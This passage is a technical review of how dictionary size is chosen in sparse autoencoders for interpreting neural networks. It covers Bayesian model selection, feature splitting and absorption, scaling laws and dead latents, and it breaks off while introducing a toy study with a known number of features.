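# Dictionary size, feature splitting and Bayesian priors over the number of features in sparse autoencoders

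## Sparse autoencoders as statistical models, and why their size must be chosen

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It describes each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long, fixed list called the dictionary. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from the parts of its computation. Researchers must choose the number of dictionary entries before training. Entries tend to split into more specific ones as the dictionary grows, so two people who study the same network with dictionaries of different sizes find different sets of entries.

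Statisticians call this kind of problem model selection. Bayesian tools for it include the Indian buffet process, which does not fix the number of components in advance, and automatic relevance determination, which switches off components that are not needed to explain the data. We need to know what statistical model a sparse autoencoder already is before we can tell whether such tools could help.

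### Activations, superposition and the dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of d numbers called the layer's activation. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, even though each is often the output of a single artificial neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 such neurons and found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

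A common explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, regardless of what a dictionary learns. In toy models of superposition, the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so once features outnumber dimensions, some directions overlap, and a readout along one picks up traces of the others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features are stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least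 half of each feature's variance unexplained.

If superposition is right, a dictionary needs more than d directions. The hypothesis gives no figure for how many more.

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation x as

x ≈ b + D z

where b is a fixed offset, D is a matrix with d rows and K columns, and z is a code of K numbers, most of them zero. Each column of D is a direction of length one. A column together with its entry in the code is a latent, and K is the dictionary size, or width. (Much of the literature calls latents "features" as well, which assumes that they match something in the network.) An encoder computes the code in one pass and a decoder turns it back into an activation:

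z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D z + b

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a matrix of encoder weights, and c is a list of K thresholds. Training adjusts W, c, D and b to make the following loss small on average over the tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, and it pushes most of them to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

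Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replace the L1 penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and zeroes the rest, so their loss is the squared error alone. TopK fixes L0 directly and, unlike the L1 penalty, doesn't shrink the active entries towards zero. The experimenter still sets k and K by hand.

Researchers have chosen very different values of K. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the same 512-neuron layer, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score to guide such choices. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. A run with hundreds of active latents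 per token could score better than a much sparser one if its reconstruction error was low. They instead relied on inspecting latents by hand, counting how often latents fire, checking the reconstruction loss, and testing on toy models with known answers.

### The loss as a probability model

The loss has a second reading, which goes back to work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field in the 1990s on how the visual system codes images. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, apply it to sparse autoencoders. Suppose that a two-step random process had produced each activation. The process first draws a code, with each of its K entries independent and small values more likely than large ones:

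p(zᵢ) = ν exp(−ν zᵢ), for zᵢ ≥ 0

This is the positive half of a Laplace distribution, and ν sets how quickly the probability falls away. The process then multiplies the code by the dictionary and adds Gaussian noise ε of variance σ² in each dimension:

x = b + D z + ε

The distribution p(z) is the prior, which describes the codes before anyone has seen the activation. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood, the probability of the activation given the code, to yield the posterior p(z | x, D), which describes the codes afterwards. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

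−ln p(z | x, D) = ‖x − b − D z‖² / 2σ² + ν‖z‖₁ + constant

Multiplying through by 2σ² and setting λ = 2σ²ν gives the autoencoder's loss. The code that minimises this loss is therefore the most probable code under the posterior, or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for any sparsity penalty, with the dictionary held fixed. Because λ combines an assumption about noise (σ²) with an assumption about codes (ν), it is not purely a sparsity setting, and the loss cannot separate the two assumptions.

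TopK fits the scheme with a different prior. Lubana and colleagues interpret it as picking a set of k latents out of K, with every such set equally likely, and then drawing the active values uniformly. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses another prior, in which each latent's strength is the sum of a random number of contributions, and treats the TopK encoder as an approximate way of finding the MAP code under that prior. There too, k is set externally rather than learned through the objective.

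What training returns, then, is a set of point estimates: one dictionary, one offset, and one code for each token. Even the code is only an approximate MAP estimate, because the encoder guesses it in a single pass where classical sparse coding would run a separate optimisation for every activation. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a limit on such guesses. When latents are either on or off and their directions overlap without being parallel, no encoder that computes a latent from one fixed projection of the input can give the exact posterior probability that the latent is on. (TopK escapes the theorem, since whether one latent fires depends on all the others.)

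The procedure does not average over other codes that would explain an activation nearly as well, or over other dictionaries that would fit the corpus nearly as well. K appears in the formula only as a matrix dimension.

### Why the minimum loss never rises with width

Take the best possible autoencoder with K latents and write L(K) for its loss. Now add one more latent, pointing in any direction, with encoder weights of zero and a negative threshold. It never fires. Every code has one extra zero, every reconstruction stays as it was, and so does every penalty. The best autoencoder with K + 1 latents must do at least as well as this one, so

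L(K + 1) ≤ L(K)

The same argument works for TopK, because a latent with zero encoder weights never displaces a positive entry. Since the inequality holds at every K, no finite width can achieve a lower loss than all larger widths.

Latents that never fire are common in practice. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Up to 90 percent of their latents died without countermeasures, while 7 percent were dead in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures. Dead latents came with substantially worse reconstruction. The inequality applies to the minimum loss, which training may not reach, so a badly trained wide autoencoder can still have a higher loss than a well-trained narrow one.

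With an L1 penalty and no limit on K, the dictionary that minimises the training loss is a copy of the training set, with one latent per token pointing in the direction of that token's activation. Here x is the activation minus the offset b. Every direction has length one, so the length of the reconstruction D z is at most ‖z‖₁, and the loss on a token with ‖x‖ > λ/2 is therefore at least λ‖x‖ − λ²/4. The copied dictionary can reach this bound on every token at once. If all activations have the same length, a ReLU encoder can implement this with a threshold high enough that each latent fires only on its own token. Gao and colleagues note the corresponding case for TopK: an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 can reconstruct perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

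Testing on held-out tokens would expose a dictionary that had memorised its training set, but it only partly helps in choosing a width. The argument about the silent latent applies equally to the average loss over all text the network could read. Held-out loss rises with width only when there is too little training data to fit the larger dictionary, so the width with the lowest held-out loss depends on how much data the experimenter collected.

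Measured error curves have the shape expected from this argument. On embeddings of scientific abstracts, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that at fixed k the normalised error falls as a power of K with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18, so each doubling of the dictionary reduces the error by about 8 to 12 percent. Gao and colleagues fit a similar law, with an added floor, to GPT-4 activations. At k = 32, their coefficients give an exponent of about 0.16 and a floor of about 0.20. These curves flatten but have no minimum, and Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck.

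One could add a penalty for each latent that is used. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) derives such an objective from a prior that gives every dictionary entry its own activation variable. This adds a penalty on the largest coefficient that each entry takes anywhere in the data. An unused latent still adds no penalty, so the minimum of the objective still never rises as the dictionary grows, but it can stop falling once no new latent would reduce the other terms by more than its own penalty. The difficulty is then choosing the size of the penalty.

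Restoring the constant that the derivation dropped would not make the loss comparable across widths either. The constant depends on K, because under the exponential prior each additional latent adds ln ν to the log density of every token's code, even where that latent's entry is zero. But ν depends on the units of the activations, and a change of units can turn ln ν from positive to negative. A density over K numbers is not comparable to a density over K + 1 numbers, so comparing widths requires averaging over the codes.

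### What averaging over the dictionary adds

Write X for the activations of all N tokens and θ for the parameters of the generative model, chiefly the dictionary. The marginal likelihood of a width, also called its evidence, is

p(X | K) = ∫ p(X | θ, K) p(θ | K) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under a model with K latents, averaged over all possible dictionaries, each weighted by its prior probability. Bayesian model selection means comparing the marginal likelihood across values of K.

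Computing p(X | θ, K) in the formula requires a second average, over the possible codes for each token. If each latent is either on or off, this is a sum over 2ᴷ codes, which Vafaii and colleagues note is generally intractable for large dictionaries. They instead use the variational free energy, an upper bound on −ln p(x | θ) obtained by replacing the true posterior over codes with a simpler distribution. Their method still learns a single dictionary rather than averaging over dictionaries.

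Averaging over codes alone is not enough to choose K. If each latent has its own learned probability of firing, adding a latent still never lowers the likelihood at the best θ, because the new latent's probability can go to zero. The penalty on size comes from the outer integral over θ.

It arises as follows. Before seeing any data, the prior has to spread its probability over all the directions that a new latent might take. After N tokens only a small neighbourhood of directions still fits, with a width in each dimension that shrinks like 1/√N. The average over the prior is therefore roughly the best likelihood multiplied by the fraction of the prior that lies in that neighbourhood, and each well-determined parameter contributes a factor of about 1/√N to the fraction. In logarithms, with m for the number of parameters and θ̂ for their best-fitting values:

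ln p(X | K) ≈ ln p(X | θ̂, K) − (m/2) ln N

This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which the statistician Gideon Schwarz derived in 1978. It omits terms that do not grow with N, including the details of the prior. One more latent adds about d parameters, the coordinates of its direction, so it costs about

(d/2) ln N nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The encoder's weights do not count, since they are a device for finding codes and play no part in the process that is supposed to have generated the data.

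### A small case, and a large one

Let activations have d = 4 dimensions and noise of variance 1. An existing dictionary has already explained what it can, and the candidate is one new latent that would fire with strength 1 on 100 particular tokens. For its direction, let each coordinate have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1 (its length is free, which makes the integral easy). Write r for the average of what the old dictionary leaves unexplained on those 100 tokens. The best-fitting direction is r itself, and adding it raises the log likelihood by 100‖r‖²/2. The exact change in the log marginal likelihood is

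(100²/101) ‖r‖²/2 − (4/2) ln 101

If r is only noise, ‖r‖² will be about 4/100 = 0.04. If r also contains a real direction of length 0.5, ‖r‖² will be about 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

| Case | Gain in best fit (nats) | Gain minus BIC cost | Exact change in log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.00 | −7.21 | −7.25 |
| Real direction, length 0.5 | 14.50 | +5.29 | +5.13 |

The best fit necessarily improves in both cases. The marginal likelihood favours leaving out the latent that fits noise by about 1,400 to 1 and including the real one by about 170 to 1, and BIC is within 0.2 nats of the exact answer each time. Unlike in practice, the example fixes in advance which tokens the latent fires on. A fit that could also choose the tokens would improve more by fitting noise.

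In an actual sparse autoencoder, the same penalty can be small when spread over the tokens on which a latent fires. For the 512-neuron layer and 8 billion activations of Bricken and colleagues, (d/2) ln N is 256 × 22.8, or about 5,800 nats per latent. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires 80,000 times in the corpus, so it needs to gain only 0.07 nats each time to offset the penalty. That is a drop in squared error of 0.15σ² on a token whose noise alone contributes 512σ². Even this overstates the penalty, because only the tokens on which a latent fires provide information about its direction. Replacing N with 80,000 halves the penalty. For a latent that never fires, the penalty vanishes because the data leave the prior on its direction unchanged.

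With billions of tokens, the penalty is slight and may not produce a stable answer. Suppose the error kept falling as K to the power −0.15, with no floor, and each width were scored by reconstruction error and BIC alone. The best width would then be 0.15 N / ln N, whatever the value of d. For 8 billion tokens that is about 53 million latents, and ten times the data would raise it about ninefold. The estimate is crude, and it favours large dictionaries because it does not penalise the codes. But it shows how a criterion that penalises size can still choose a width that depends mostly on the length of the corpus.

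The independence assumption creates a bias in the same direction. BIC sums the gains over tokens as if each token were a separate draw, and the autoencoder's own prior also treats tokens as independent. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80 percent of the variance of a language model's activation. If ten neighbouring tokens carried only as much information as one, the sum would overstate the gain from a new latent tenfold, while ln N would be too large by only 2.3.

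A full Bayesian treatment puts a prior p(K) on the width as well and asks for the posterior

p(K | X) ∝ p(X | K) p(K)

The factor p(K) contributes a term that stays fixed as data accumulate, so the posterior over K depends mostly on the marginal likelihood, and through it on the prior over directions and over how often latents fire. In this sense, "a prior over K" is shorthand for a prior over the whole dictionary, including its size. The training loss cannot choose K, because a larger dictionary never scores worse than a smaller one. The question is whether a prior over K can concentrate the posterior on a number that is a property of the network, and does not simply grow with the corpus or follow the settings of the prior.

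## What happens to features as the dictionary grows

When Bricken and colleagues trained wider dictionaries on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, latents divided into more specific ones, which they called feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, an encoding that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents has a single base64 latent, which fires on all such text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

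One of the three fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it fires on strings that decode to readable text. The digit latent predicts nearly the same next tokens as the letter latent, but gives much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never directly follows another.

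The latent for "the" splits in the same way. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". At 16,384 latents, there are separate ones for "the" in machine learning (followed by "dataset" or "classifier"), in abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and in writing on gravitation ("Lagrangian", "spacetime"). One even larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

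Bricken and colleagues linked latents from different dictionaries whenever their activations were similar enough, and found that latents at one width both split and merge to form the latents at the next. Because of the merging, this refinement is not a tree, in which each fine latent would have a single coarse parent. Changing the width therefore moves the boundaries between latents as well as changing the level of detail.

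To explain the pattern, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is "some idealized set of features" that an unlimited dictionary would return. They suggest that these features form clusters, whose members have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. A small dictionary covers each cluster with a few broader latents. It would then summarize a large dictionary, and they remark that the "correct number of features" may matter less than it first seems.

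The conjecture still implies that the idealised set of features has a particular size. A prior over K would be used to estimate that size, and splitting should stop once the dictionary reaches it. Bricken and colleagues do have evidence that their latents are reproducible. They trained a second network from a different random seed and gave it a dictionary of the same width. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second dictionary, against 0.46 for neurons. But because the width was held fixed, this comparison doesn't show whether the latents stop changing as the width grows.

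### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) systematically compared dictionary widths in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using the same sparsity penalty and 300 million tokens for each. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The last column below is calculated from the errors they report.

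| Dictionary size | L0 | Squared error | Fall in error from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

The error falls each time the dictionary doubles in size. This could be because the larger dictionary describes the same things more finely, or because it describes things the smaller one left out. Leask and colleagues distinguish the two with a method they call stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the effect on the error.

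For each latent in the larger dictionary, they first compute the cosine similarity between its direction and every direction in the smaller dictionary (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) and keep the highest value. They call the latent novel if that value is below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it is above.

The 0.7 threshold came from an experiment in which each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary was added individually to the 768-latent dictionary. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, which means they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Latents above 0.7 tended to raise it, because the combined dictionary added nearly the same contribution twice.

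The stitching itself has two stages:

1. Add the novel latents one at a time. L0 rises, because there are more latents to fire.
2. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary with a similarity above 0.7. The links form connected groups. For each group, take out the old latents and put in the new ones. L0 falls on average.

By the end, the smaller dictionary has turned into the larger one.

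Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent dictionary. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10 percent, roughly half of the 18 percent gap between the two. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small dictionary is a summary of a large one, since some of what the large one describes is missing from the small one altogether.

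The effect of the swaps is less clear. According to the main results, they lower the error on average, but according to a caption in the appendix, they generally raise it. Both could be true if a few swaps lower it by a lot. In both accounts, swaps make the code sparser, so reconstruction latents seem to improve sparsity more than accuracy.

The threshold is also a heuristic. It was 0.4 for two dictionaries on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the share of latents that count as novel depends on where it is set. Even so, GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size share far more latents than dictionaries of different sizes. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94 percent of latents had a match above 0.7, compared with 57 percent in the step from 768 to 1,536 latents.

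### Latents made out of other latents

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller dictionary, which would result from combining latents but not from splitting them. Leask and colleagues illustrate combination with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent these with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. If a larger dictionary instead has nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary's representation is sparser but contains no new information about colours or shapes.

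A meta-SAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the directions of another sparse autoencoder to look for directions that combine several features. One meta-SAE, trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

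Leask and colleagues checked that these decompositions carry information. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73 percent of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest ordinary one and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

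They conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic, but the evidence may support a slightly weaker claim. The meta-SAE explains 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions, so the components of "Einstein" do not capture a good deal of it. Bricken and colleagues also suppose that related features have overlapping directions because they affect the output in similar ways. If so, a meta-SAE would pick up the overlap even if the network had a separate feature for Einstein.

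Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and their methods do not identify a correct width. They advise trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task. When they used the single best latent to predict a label, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of width varied across datasets. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 small with 61 labelling tasks and found that wider dictionaries generally did better.

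### Absorption

Feature splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. One of these autoencoders has two latents for words that start with L, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital. Anyone who finds both can still recover the concept by combining them. The researchers also found a more troublesome pattern, which they call feature absorption. In these cases, a latent for a general concept fails to fire on particular examples because a more specific latent represents the concept instead.

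First letters are a useful test because the right answer is known for every word. For each letter, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations directly) was trained and compared with the latent that best matched it. In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the latent for "starts with S" has an F1 score of 0.81. F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for the word "short" fires instead.

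That latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on this token, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Zeroing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, the effect disappeared.

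Sparsity rewards this whenever one feature implies another. Suppose a parent feature ("starts with S") fires on 25 percent of tokens and a child feature ("short") on 5 percent, always together with the parent. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. Two dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| | Latents active when both features are present | L1 penalty on such a token (in units of λ) | Average L1 penalty over all tokens |
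|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | parent and child | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 |
| Absorption | one latent that points along parent + child | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27 |

Absorption cuts the penalty by about 10 percent without reducing accuracy. Shi and colleagues caution that results for a restricted family of dictionaries like this do not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. But training did find the absorbing solution in a toy model where Chanin and colleagues used these firing rates, with four features in 50 dimensions and a dictionary of four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they fired independently, but when the child fired only with the parent, the parent's latent did not fire on the child's tokens.

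The toy dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, but the latents still did not match the features. The sparsity penalty caused this mismatch, so using a prior to set K to the true number of features would not by itself fix it.

Too small a dictionary causes a different error, which Shi and colleagues describe as hedging: with fewer latents than features, the autoencoder can reduce its error by merging correlated features into one latent. Widening the dictionary should relieve hedging, but it makes absorption worse. Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as a fraction of the words whose first letter the probe gets right. It counts those on which all the latents for that letter are silent and a single other latent carries the information. The rate rises with both width and sparsity, and Shi and colleagues put the highest averages in this sweep at about 0.35.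 The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed work. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including TopK ones, and doubt that changing the width or sparsity can remove it. (Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of several widths together, are one attempt at a remedy.)

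### Whether splitting ever stops

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same activation, a single latent pointing along their sum could make the same contribution to the reconstruction with a smaller L1 penalty. The reduction in penalty from absorption therefore doesn't depend on one feature implying another. With no limit on width, splitting can continue until the dictionary is the copy of the training set described earlier.

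So the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues, taken literally, is false for the L1 loss. A weaker version could still be true, in which latents correspond to features over some range of dictionary sizes before they start to correspond to individual tokens, but then we need a way to find that range.

For some data, splitting stops early. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives the example of points arranged in a cross in two dimensions. The offset settles at the centre, the data lie along four rays from it, and an optimal dictionary uses only four latents even when 30 are available. With no sparsity penalty, the size of the smallest optimal dictionary depends on how many rays from the offset are needed to hit every datapoint. A penalty can reduce that size, because points close to the offset then activate no latents. For a small dictionary to be optimal for a network's activations,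 the activations would have to lie along a few rays, but those of tokens that mix features in varying proportions do not.

### How the error falls with width

One might still hope to see the right width in the error curve, as a point where further latents stop helping. In full, the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries is as follows, with k active latents and the error measured relative to always predicting the mean activation:

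error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln K − 0.042 ln k ln K) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term falls as a power of K. The second does not depend on K at all. For k = 32 the formula gives:

| Dictionary size | Part that falls with width | Constant part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

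At nearly 17 million latents, two thirds of the predicted error comes from the constant term, which does not shrink as the dictionary grows. Increasing the number of active latents, k, from 32 to 128 makes width more useful, raising the exponent from 0.16 to 0.22, but it only lowers the constant to 0.18.

If a network had a fixed number of equally important features, the error should fall until the dictionary had a latent for each, then level off sharply. The fitted curve has no sharp bend. A true count could still exist, because features whose importance tails off gradually would also give a smooth curve, but we can't determine the count from the curve. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error, so any count would be specific to one network.

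Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant term reflects unstructured noise in the activations, or structure of some other kind, rather than a complete dictionary. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation. They fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the exponent varies from layer to layer and that the geometry of the activations predicts this variation better than depth alone.

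They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces whose geometry they could vary directly. The surface's number of dimensions governed how fast the error fell with width, and its curvature governed the error that remained at the largest width. A sparse sum of straight directions fits a curved surface imperfectly, and adding latents does not fully fix this. The evidence from the language models is weaker than the number of autoencoders suggests, because most layers have only two widths in common, which is too few to detect a constant term in the error.

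### Which latents appear, and how many are used

Width also affects which concepts get a latent at all. In dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the width needed for a concept to have a latent is systematically related to how often the concept occurs. Leask and colleagues cite chemical elements as an example, since some have their own latent in a larger dictionary for this model but not in a smaller one.

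We would expect this from the loss, because a latent that fires ten times as often has ten times the effect on the average loss. Suppose the r-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/r, as words roughly do, and the most common concepts get latents first. Then a concept ten times rarer needs a dictionary ten times wider. On this account, a concept can be missing from a dictionary because it is rare in the text, even if the network represents it.

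So far K has been the number of latents that the experimenter provides. We can also count how many are used at least once in a sample of N tokens, which is the occupied count, K+. If a network had a limited number of features, we might expect K+ to level off as K grows, with the spare latents left unused. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, report the right kind of measurement, though for an image generator and not a language model. Their data are 50,000 gradients, each of which describes how to change the model's representation of the word "monster" to turn one picture of a monster into another. They trained six dictionaries on this one sample with k = 32:

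| Dictionary size (K) | Latents used at least once (K+) | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

K+, the occupied count, grows roughly as the square root of the dictionary's width. Each doubling of the width raises it by 41 to 49 percent, and the last doubling raises it as much as the second. These data concern a single word, but they show no sign of a limit. Skierś and colleagues nevertheless interpret them as diminishing returns and use the smallest dictionary.

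The occupied count also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents had only 12 million alive, whereas their own largest dictionary had about 15 million of 16 million alive because they took measures to prevent dead latents. The networks differ, but it would be odd to conclude from these counts that GPT-4 has 3 million more features. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, dead latents appeared only in the sparsest dictionaries, and all were active again by the end of training. The count alone does not show whether an unused latent is unnecessary for representing the data or whether training failed to put it to use.

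Other recent comparisons of widths have the same problem. *Med-SegLens* (2026) tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations of a model that outlines structures in medical images. The narrowest gave broad latents that were harder to interpret, and the widest gave more splitting and many more dead latents, so the study chose 16. That is a reasonable working choice, but it might have been different with better methods for reducing dead latents.

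*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's language model Qwen3-1.7B, at the same target L0. On attention-layer outputs, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently, and at one layer the wider dictionary explained unusually little of the variance. He, Wang and colleagues suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test for either.

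The poor fit at that one layer is at least as likely to come from training, since a wide dictionary never has to fit worse than a narrow one. He and colleagues used the same learning rate at both widths, but Gao and colleagues found that for TopK autoencoders, the largest learning rate that still converges shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the dictionary's width. A fourfold increase in width would therefore halve it.

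## Three explanations of splitting, and the count each implies

In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the". The network might represent "the" in abstract algebra and "the" in machine learning as separate features with similar directions, which smaller dictionaries had merged. It might instead represent the word and the subject of the text as two separate features, with each latent combining a word with a subject. Or the subject might vary continuously, with each latent covering part of the range.

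These possibilities have different implications for K*, the true number of features in the process that generated the activations. If the features are separate, K* is large but finite, and a wide enough dictionary would reach it. If the latents are combinations, K* is smaller than the width at which they appear. If the variation is continuous, the number of latents depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be.

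### Close features that a small dictionary merges

Suppose that two features never occur together, have strength 1, and point in directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9. A single latent halfway between them leaves a squared error of (1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05 on each of their tokens. A second latent could remove that error by splitting the pair, or it could represent a missing feature that is perpendicular to all the others, which would remove an error of 1 each time that feature occurs. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, splitting the pair reduces the total error more only when the missing feature is more than twenty times rarer than the pair. So a growing dictionary would cover common, isolated features first, split tight clusters later, and stop splitting once every feature had its own latent.

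In 2015, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved a theorem about when data determine such a dictionary. It applies to activations that are exact sums of at most k feature directions, and it requires that no two different codes with at most k active entries produce the same activation. Any 2k of the directions must therefore be linearly independent, which is possible only if 2k ≤ d. Given enough activations with enough different combinations of features, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs each one using at most k active latents has the original directions, apart from order and scaling.

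Charles Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result in 2019 to noisy data and to dictionaries larger than the true one. Some of the original directions must still appear in these larger dictionaries, but the theorem guarantees fewer of them as the overestimate grows.

This guarantee must have a limit, as the case k = 2 shows. Any two features span a plane, and two other directions in that plane, set slightly wider apart, can reproduce every non-negative combination of the pair. A dictionary with two such directions for each pair never needs more than two active latents, yet it contains none of the original features. For 5,000 features, it would have about 25 million latents.

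Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also requires that, for each feature, the sets of active features in the data that include it have no other member in common. Absorption arises where this condition fails. If "short" never occurs without "starts with S", then every set that includes "short" also includes "starts with S", and the theorem does not apply.

### A toy study with a known count

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from a known number of features. The activations had 1,000 dimensions and came from 500, 1,000 or 5,000 features with nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature was present with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The autoencoders used an L1 penalty, had between 20 and 10,000 latents, and were each trained on 50 million activations.

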